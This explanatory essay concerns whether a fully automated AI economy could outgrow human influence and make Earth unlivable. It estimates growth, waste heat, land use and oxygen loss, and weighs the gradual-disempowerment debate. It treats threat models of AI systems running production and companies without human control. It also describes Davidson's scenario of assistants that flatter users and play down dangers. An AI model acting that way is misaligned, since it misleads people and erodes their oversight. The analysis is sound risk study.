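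People might have only a few tasks left to do. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because people freed from the other nineteen could do the remaining one. Such an economy would lose money if everyone died. But it would need only its own technicians, and it could keep them in air-conditioned housing with filtered air and imported food, without needing a livable planet.

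### How fast automated industry could grow

Binder estimates the speed of such an economy from government tables that list what each American industry buys from every other. Each industry's output has to cover the materials that production uses up, replacements for worn-out equipment, and new equipment for growth. For an economy with a single product, the condition is

1 = a + (δ + g)k

Here a is the share of output that production uses up as materials, k is the equipment needed for each unit of yearly output, δ is the fraction of equipment that wears out each year, and g is the fastest rate at which the economy can grow. If a is 0.5, k is 0.6 and δ is 0.1, then g is 0.73 a year, and the economy doubles in just under a year. These inputs are invented, but Binder solves the equivalent problem for 402 real industries and also finds a doubling time of roughly a year. At Growiec and Prettner's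 growth rate of 30% a year, the economy doubles in about two years and eight months.

Today's economy grows more slowly because nobody can manufacture workers. A new factory is worth little without staff, so people consume about four fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace old equipment. If robots did the work, output could go back into making more factories and robots. The estimate assumes full automation, no new technology beyond that, and owners who reinvest everything. If they reinvested half, the economy would double every 20 months.

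In Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, shortages of raw materials barely slow this growth. Mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc from poorer ores might take two or three times as much equipment, but mining is a small part of the economy. Oil would run short by the time the economy had grown about fourfold. One reader of the post suspects chip-making would be the real bottleneck, since it is extremely complex and slow to expand. Binder answers that chips are a small fraction of the equipment the economy needs, so it could build many chip factories at once, but he admits he hasn't studied the problem in detail.

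*The AI industrial explosion part 3* finds that growth would be faster still without the buildings and services that exist only for human workers. A factory with no staff needs no ventilation, toilets or safe walkways. A company would save money by leaving them out, so competition would make workplaces uninhabitable well before pollution did the same to a country.

Energy is the tightest limit on growth. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* estimates that, with present technology and no spending on human workers' needs, the economy could grow at a rate of at most 1.15 a year on fossil fuels, doubling in about seven months, or 0.48 a year on solar electricity, doubling in about seventeen. Binder writes that climate effects, rather than supply, ultimately limit the burning of coal and gas. That limit exists only if someone minds the effects. Companies that didn't mind them, and whose rivals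 were also growing as fast as they could, would do better to use fossil fuels for as long as they lasted.

The world burns about 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year. If that rose by 30% a year, industry would use up Halstead's high estimate of 3 trillion recoverable tonnes in about 17 years, and if it doubled every year, in about eight. Coal mining might not be able to expand that fast, but industry could still commit the planet to the full 7°C of warming in less time than governments took to deal with acid rain.

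Growth in solar power may speed up. *Part 4* describes a simple system of thin panels, wires and batteries. In about ten days, it would generate as much energy as it took to make, compared with about a year for present panels. Including the factories that build it, the system could double in weeks. Its parts would last only one year, since an economy growing that fast would not need durable ones. Some of the technology is not yet in large-scale use, and other sectors, such as chip-making, might not keep up.

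Short-lived panels would also pollute. The design contains lead, which damages children's brains but does not harm robots. A system fifty times the size of today's energy supply would contain about 61 million tonnes of it. If the panels lasted a year and recyclers lost 1% of the lead, about 600,000 tonnes would escape annually. That is more than the world's cars released each year at the height of leaded petrol, though much of it would go into soil and water instead of the air people breathe.

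### Waste heat

Even a clean source such as nuclear power warms the planet directly, through its waste heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, take world energy use as 180,000 terawatt-hours a year, a steady 20 terawatts or so. Dividing by the Earth's surface area gives

20 × 10¹² W / 5.1 × 10¹⁴ m² ≈ 0.04 W/m²

Waste heat from human energy use is about 0.04 W/m², which hardly matters yet compared with the 2.7 W/m² trapped by the greenhouse gases people have added. A hundredfold rise in energy use would bring waste heat to 4 W/m², about the same as the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. That rise would take about 230 years if energy use grew 2% a year, its average since the industrial revolution began, and about 18 years if it grew 30% a year.

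Balbi and Lingam calculate the warming by requiring the planet to radiate as much heat as it receives:

ΔT = T₀ [(1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1]

T₀ is the Earth's present average temperature (288 kelvin, or 15°C), Q is the waste heat per square metre, S is the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere (1,360 W/m²), and A is the fraction of sunlight the Earth reflects (30%). The table applies the formula to a growing economy that gets all its energy from sources such as nuclear power.

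| Warming from waste heat alone | Energy use compared with today | Years at 2% growth | Years at 30% growth | What the warming could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2°C | 100 times | 233 | 18 | Add about as much again as people have caused so far |
| 6°C | 510 times | 315 | 24 | Cause a global collapse of biodiversity |
| 12°C | 1,050 times | 351 | 27 | Push wet-bulb peaks past 35°C where most people live |
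| 42°C | 4,300 times | 423 | 32 | Start a "moist greenhouse", in which the planet loses its water |

The formula leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, so it gives only 1.2°C of warming for 4 W/m², while full climate models give about 3°C. With those feedbacks, 12°C of warming would take about 400 times today's energy use instead of 1,050. An economy growing at 30% a year would reach that level only four years sooner, because its energy use would multiply so quickly. For the same reason, cutting waste heat by nine tenths would delay the warming by only about nine years. The ocean would delay it further, since it takes decades to warm.

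Waste heat would eventually harm machines too. *Waste-heat and economic growth in the very long run* (2025) models an economy in which the heat damages production, and finds that growth can continue only if something is done about it. But the heat would endanger people first. At 42°C of warming, the planet's average temperature would be 57°C, and industry would need refrigeration almost everywhere. By then, energy use would have doubled twice since the heat first put people in mortal danger. Two doublings take 71 years at 2% growth and about five at 30%.

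### Solar power and land

Solar panels on the ground mostly avoid this extra heat. Their electricity eventually turns into heat, but most of the sunlight they absorb would have heated bare soil anyway. They add heat only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. Suppose 100 watts of sunlight fall on soil that reflects 25 of them, and a panel in the same place reflects 10 and produces 20 watts of electricity. The panel adds 15 watts of heat to the planet. A nuclear power station adds about 60 watts to deliver the same 20 watts of electricity, because only about a third of its heat becomes electricity. A panel adds more heat over bright desert sand, which reduces its advantage, and almost none over dark seawater.

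Balbi and Lingam found a similar result for an idealised solar panel. If it were perfectly black and converted all the light it caught into electricity, it would add at most 30% as much heat as a nuclear or fossil source of the same power.

Solar power needs land. *Part 4* estimates that panels on all the world's land would supply 6,000 terawatts, which is 300 times today's energy use, or about 40 watts per square metre. At that rate, supplying today's 20 terawatts would take 500,000 square kilometres, about the area of Spain. Supplying a hundred times as much would take 50 million square kilometres, slightly more than the world's crops and pasture now occupy. An economy using that much energy would therefore either heat the planet as much as a doubling of carbon dioxide would or cover about as much land as farming does now.

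Panels could go on deserts and the sea first, but whether they would depends on prices, and farmers would struggle to outbid solar developers for land. Cropland yields about 0.06 watts of food energy per square metre, and the same field would produce about 700 times as much energy under panels. Scarce materials would eventually stop the expansion, but only at a late stage. *Part 4* finds that known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at around 100 terawatts, though a different design could probably do without the caesium, and seawater contains plenty of iodine. Tin would become a constraint near 1,000 terawatts. Known copper resources would be enough for about 1,700 terawatts, by which time panels would cover more than a quarter of the land.

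Covering all of it with panels would also warm the planet. With the reflectivities in the example above, the panels would add about 9 W/m² across the planet, more than twice the effect of doubling carbon dioxide. But people would lose their farmland long before they felt the warming.

### Oxygen

In Critch's stories, people run out of oxygen as well as land and water. Burning fossil fuel that contains a tonne of carbon takes about 3.7 tonnes of oxygen, including the oxygen that combines with the fuel's hydrogen. The world burns 10 billion tonnes of carbon in fossil fuel a year, which removes nearly 40 billion tonnes of oxygen from the air. The atmosphere contains about 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen, so it loses about 0.003% a year. At the present rate, the oxygen would last some 30,000 years.

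Fuel would run out long before oxygen did. Burning 3 trillion tonnes of carbon would take 11 trillion tonnes of oxygen, less than 1% of the total, and lower oxygen's share of the air from 20.95% to about 20.75%, which nobody would notice. People in La Paz, Bolivia, breathe about a third less oxygen than people at sea level. To reduce oxygen at sea level that much, industry would have to burn more than 100 trillion tonnes of carbon, at least 35 times what it could plausibly dig up. The carbon dioxide would probably kill people before oxygen fell that far, since air containing 4% carbon dioxide is immediately dangerous.

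Destroying the forests wouldn't suffocate anyone either. Living plants make oxygen, but decay and breathing use up nearly all of it, so the amount in the air hardly depends on any one year's growth. If every plant died and all the organic matter in the soil rotted, the air would again lose around 1% of its oxygen. The geochemist Wallace Broecker made much the same argument in 1970, when some people feared that pollution would use up the oxygen.

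Machines have little other use for oxygen. Rusting iron consumes some, but the iron must first be smelted from ore, which is mostly iron oxide, and electric smelting releases that oxygen. Removing a third of the atmosphere's oxygen by rusting would take about 900 trillion tonnes of iron, or half a million years of steel production at today's rate. An economy with a reason to remove oxygen, such as preventing corrosion, could do so more cheaply inside its own buildings. On the timescales that matter here, loss of land and fresh water, heat, and poisons are more realistic routes to extinction than oxygen depletion, which is not a realistic one.

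### Industry in space

Factories in space would not heat the Earth or take up its farmland. Balbi and Lingam describe three possible futures for a civilisation whose energy use is growing: its energy use levels off, it makes its planet uninhabitable, or it expands into space. They suggest that a civilisation that expands could move energy-intensive industry into orbit or onto lifeless worlds.

Generating power in space would limit the heating of Earth only if the power were also used in space. A satellite that beamed power to the ground would bring in sunlight that would otherwise miss the planet, and all of it would become extra heat. In this respect, orbital power used on Earth is as bad as nuclear power and worse than solar panels on the ground. A sunshade in orbit could offset the warming, but it would also reduce the light reaching crops and those panels.

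Cooling is harder in a vacuum, though not impossible, because there is no air or water to carry heat away and machines can only radiate it. A surface at 45°C radiates about 580 watts per square metre from each side, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need a radiator of nearly one square kilometre, as well as about three square kilometres of solar panels.

Launching all this takes energy too. A rocket the size of SpaceX's Starship burns roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane to lift 100 tonnes, or about 500 megajoules per kilogram of cargo. A solar array that produces 100 watts per kilogram, about what good ones manage today, would take two months to generate just the energy used to launch it. The minimal ground system in *Part 4* takes ten days to generate all the energy that went into it. Factories on the Moon might eventually remove the need for these launches, but the first factories would have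 to come from Earth.

For companies competing on speed, then, the Earth would be the better place to build until it became crowded or very hot. The price of a launch also doesn't include the value of the farmland it would spare, so a company that needed no food would have no reason to pay extra to build in space. Once industry began to leave, it would have to move quickly to make a difference, because an economy growing at 30% a year in the table goes from 100 times today's energy use to 1,050 times in nine years.

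## Whether people would keep their economic and political weight

A company that needs no food has no reason of its own to spare farmland, but people could give it one. They could outbid the company for the land, own the company and order it to stop, or elect a government that protects farms. They could do any of these things without a job. Pollution could therefore still be restrained after human labour was no longer needed, if people kept their influence as buyers, owners and voters.

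### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubt that people would keep their influence. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well now for two reasons. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Economies and governments also can't function without human work, so they have to keep most people fed, educated and willing to cooperate. In a follow-up post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Jan Kulveit treats the need for human work as the more important reason, and expects institutions to serve people less well once that need is gone.

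Governments have starved and killed their own people. But they needed people to run them, and Kulveit and colleagues write that such systems eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. This resembles the opening argument about pollution, but applies to society as a whole. If machines did the work, a system could keep running without meeting people's basic needs at all.

People could lose their economic and political weight without any AI seeking power. A company replaces its staff because its rivals have replaced theirs, as in Critch's industrial dehumanization, and a government automates its offices and army because other governments have. The resulting disempowerment can be relative or absolute. If it is relative, people may be richer than ever while the part of the economy that responds to them shrinks. If it is absolute, they can't afford necessities, because machines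 outbid them for land, energy and raw materials or because nobody maintains the supply chains that feed them.

### Buyers

Shoppers have occasionally cut pollution on their own. After the 1974 warning about the ozone layer, Americans more than halved their purchases of aerosol sprays, according to Cass Sunstein. But roll-on deodorant was an easy substitute, and boycotts have done little about carbon dioxide. People's ordinary spending matters more than their boycotts. Household spending makes up about 70% of US output, so most companies would lose their customers if people died or became destitute.

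Most of that money comes from wages. If wages disappeared and nothing replaced them, people would have to compete for land against companies with far more to spend. Suppose that people and automated companies each devote a fixed fraction of their budget to land. People then get the fraction

H / (H + M)

H is what people spend on land, including through the price of food, and M is what the companies spend. Suppose people start with 99% of the spending, and their budget grows by 3% a year while the companies' grows by 30%, the top of Growiec and Prettner's range. The companies would have half the land after about 20 years. After 30 years, people's incomes would be 2.4 times as high and they would have 8% of the land.

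People would give up other things to keep eating. If they spent ten times as large a share of their incomes on land, they would still have nearly half of the land after 30 years, but only 8% after 40. The numbers are invented. The example also treats the companies' budget as separate from people's, which is the most disputed point because people ultimately own companies at present.

No buyer, however rich, can outbid a polluter for a stable climate, because nobody sells one. Somebody has to forbid the pollution or make it expensive.

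### Owners

Shareholders can intervene in a company directly. In 2021 Engine No. 1, an investment fund with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, won three seats on its board after persuading larger investors that the oil company wasn't ready for a shift away from fossil fuels. ExxonMobil has since increased its oil production, so the episode is better evidence that owners can influence a company than that they usually want it to move away from fossil fuels.

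In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the main published reply to Kulveit and colleagues, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought argues that if machines did all the work and earned no wages, all income would go to the human owners of capital, so humanity's share would not fall. If machines did earn wages, he argues, competition from new machines would push wages down to roughly the cost of running the machines, and governments could tax the rest. Davidson also does not see why competition would favour machines that own property, since a human owner can let a machine make money unsupervised and still keep the profits.

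Like Christiano and Shulman in 2021, he thinks people as a whole would lose out mainly if AI weren't aligned with them. He guesses that aligned AI leaving everyone powerless is about a tenth as likely as either a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among a few people.

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Patel published in December 2025, examines that concentration. They argue that saving by the rich tended to raise wages in the past, because extra tools are of little use without more workers to use them. If robots can use the tools, this check on inequality disappears. Capital's share of income, historically 20–40% in developed countries, then rises towards 100%, and those who save the most move permanently ahead. For example, if capital earns 30% a year, a family that saves 90% of its income will be about nine times as rich after 30 years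 as one that started with the same wealth and saved 60%.

Inequality would be extreme even if everyone saved at the same rate. Economists measure it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. They suggest that incomes after full automation might settle at around 0.95. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

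All this requires machines that can replace people almost everywhere. If a few important tasks still needed people, wages could take a larger share of income than now, as Trammell and Patel acknowledge. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, therefore asks separately whether labour's share would fall to zero and whether a worldwide tax on capital would then be almost the only remedy. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Dos Capital* that economic arguments about AI often leave key assumptions unstated. One assumption that matters here is that courts and police would keep enforcing the property rights of people who contributed nothing but capital.

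Later models add detail about where the income goes. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) examines whether income from automation can keep financing more automation, so that investment no longer depends on workers' savings. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) considers machines owned by households, the state or foreigners. It finds that the United States, where the owners are based, needs almost the opposite policies from Britain, which would pay income to those owners abroad. British savers who held no shares couldn't order a clean-up as owners, but their government could still regulate anything in Britain.

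David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, doubts that ownership is as secure as the reply assumes. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he points out that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. The precedent is imperfect because the aristocrats fell behind other people, who also needed breathable air. They also owned land when the growth was in factories, whereas today's big investors own the AI companies. The comparison fits ordinary homeowners better. Property makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and Trammell and Patel expect a cheap house to be of little use to an automated economy.

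Fewer owners might even mean less pollution. Under the formula Nordhaus applied to countries, someone who owned a tenth of the world economy would bear about a tenth of the economic damage from each tonne of carbon dioxide, instead of an average person's eight-billionth, and so would have a real reason to prevent it. But such a fortune would consist largely of machines that tolerate heat, so the damage to it could be small, and a few people can protect their own bodies cheaply. Davidson suggests that, at worst, leaders could sit in a bunker while "ferocious economic/military competition unfolds above". He means this as a reason to expect the leaders to survive, but everyone outside the bunker could still face the unlivable planet of Critch's stories.

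He also doubts that companies would have a strong incentive to harm people, such as by emitting a great deal or no longer making food, and asks for concrete cases. Binder's estimates suggest one possible case. With present technology, an automated economy could grow more than twice as fast on fossil fuels as on solar power, so an owner who chose solar would give up a lot of growth. If the quicker solar design worked, that incentive would disappear, but solar panels would compete more with crops.

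### Voters

Governments did most of the past work of cleaning up pollution, because a law can bind every company at once and protect things that nobody sells. Kulveit and colleagues think governments listen to citizens partly because they need them. Taxes on people's income and pay brought in more than four fifths of US federal revenue in fiscal year 2025. Governments also need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an order and whose families live among everyone else. In an automated economy, tax revenue would come from company profits, and an automated army would not refuse orders.

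One precedent is the rentier state, political scientists' term for a state that lives largely on oil income and so depends less on its citizens. *Position* (2026) compares an AI economy to such states to argue for a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, and calls on governments to pass it while they still have a reason to care. The paper overstates its case by describing most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. The average citizen of Saudi Arabia or Oman is fairly comfortable but can't vote the ruler out. Norway also earns a great deal from oil and has remained a democracy, probably because it was one long before it found oil. These cases support a narrower warning, that a government can more easily refuse its citizens a say when it has income that doesn't depend on them.

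The obvious remedy for lost wages is to tax the machines' owners and pay everybody an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that this would make people dependent on the state, which would have great leverage over them while they had none over it. Davidson proposes giving people capital instead. The state would give everyone a sum from taxes on AI, require them by law to invest it, and let them spend only the yearly returns. Their income wouldn't depend on each year's budget, but it would still depend on a law that a later government could repeal.

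Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy. They expect redistribution to become easier in one way, because it would no longer discourage hard work. They also argue that power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to make them. They think a society could give people enough of this destructive power to demand a say, but they don't explain how it could do so safely.

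Their more serious worry is that robot factories can be built anywhere. If capital earns 5% a year, investors who send all their new money to a country with lower taxes will have twice as much there as in the country they are avoiding after about a decade. If it earns 100%, this takes a year. Trammell and Patel are writing about taxes, but a strict pollution rule also lowers profits and would drive investment away just as fast. The country that attracted it might soon outgrow everyone who wanted to sanction it. Land is an exception because investors can't move it abroad, so a country could keep protecting its own farms and rivers after it had lost any influence over the world's air.

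For now, voters want limits on AI. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, and in November 2026 voters backed limits on data centres in local ballot measures. These results are relevant to an objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which finds that gradual scenarios assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. People who are losing their incomes may well interrupt that progress. Davidson likewise expects people to notice a slow loss of power and respond, with help from AI.

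Davidson also tried to imagine how that response could fail. In his scenario, people come to prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant dangers. Companies stop offering blunter ones, and governments favour systems that justify whatever they are already doing to compete. Some people still give warnings, but others take them as insults. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely. He finds it hard to believe that people wouldn't see their own deaths coming.

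### What the present figures measure

American workers' share of income is at or near a record low. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total earned from production, in the third quarter of 2026. That share was 53.0% in 2021 and 50.9% in 2025, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income*. The newspaper expects 2026 to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, though the Bureau's figure for 1929 itself was also below half, at 49.5%.

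Another official measure tells much the same story over a longer period. The headline of the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* gives the latest figure. The share was 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, according to a chart published by Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. Most of the decline therefore came before modern AI. (It also sits badly with Kulveit and colleagues' remark that labour's share has stayed at about 60% for over a century, which they base on a different set of data.)

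The labour share has not fallen steadily. Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes drops in the 2000s and another sharp one after the COVID pandemic. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economist Jared Bernstein reports an estimate by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick that about a third of the longer decline is labour income that tax rules encourage people to report as profit. Many of these people work in finance, health care and professional services, and own the businesses they work for.

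A falling wage share means more income goes to owners, but they are human too, so the total going to humans need not fall. If pay fell to zero and every adult held an equal stake in the machines, ordinary people might have more economic weight than they have now. Wages matter as much as they do because stakes are so unequal. The Federal Reserve's 2022 survey found that 58% of American families owned shares, including through pensions. In its quarterly accounts, which leave out shares in workplace pensions, the richest tenth of households hold about 87% of shares and mutual funds, and the poorest half hold about 1%. If wages stopped tomorrow and nobody redistributed anything, people would still own everything, but about two in five American families would own no shares.

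Wages and ownership don't show who is making the decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that workers will compete against teams that combine people and AI before they compete against AI alone. If the assistant distorts what its human partner wanted but the team still outperforms other workers, more and more work will reflect values that nobody chose. Everyone on these teams would still be paid, so the official figures would show no problem.

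### Signs of fading human weight

Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to record AI's share of output as a category separate from labour and capital. They also propose tracking how much AI systems spend without supervision and what fraction of major corporate decisions these systems make. No official agency publishes such a series.

Trade among automated companies, which characterizes Critch's production web, would be hard to interpret because companies at some stages of production have always sold mostly to other companies, as when a mine sells ore to a smelter. The warning would be a fall, year after year, in the share of output that reached people through shops or government services while total output grew. A building boom can look the same for a while, since it also involves companies buying equipment, but its investors expect human customers in the end. In the Forethought interview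 *will automation cause runaway inequality*, Trammell discusses how to measure whether capital is coming to reproduce itself. One way would be to repeat Binder's calculation each year with the human labour that every industry still needed.

A second thing to watch is whether AI systems come to own property. No major country lets an AI system own land or shares in its own name, but the legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that American law may already allow software to control a company that has no human members. A large and growing number of such companies, free to reinvest their profits and lobby governments, would undermine Davidson's main point, because their income would no longer go to people. Davidson would want a human to ultimately own any such company, unless there were strong evidence that its AI was deeply aligned.

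Prices would be a more direct warning sign for the planet than wages. Americans spend about a tenth of their disposable income on food. If that share rose for many years while the economy boomed and farmland shrank, machines would be outbidding people for land, whatever happened to wages.

The clearest evidence that people had lost their economic and political weight would be orders that had no effect. A board might vote to stop draining a town's aquifer, or a court might order a plant to close, and the pumps or the plant would keep running. One case would not be enough, because companies run by people defy orders too. The evidence would be stronger if owners and courts regularly gave such orders and could find no one able to carry them out.
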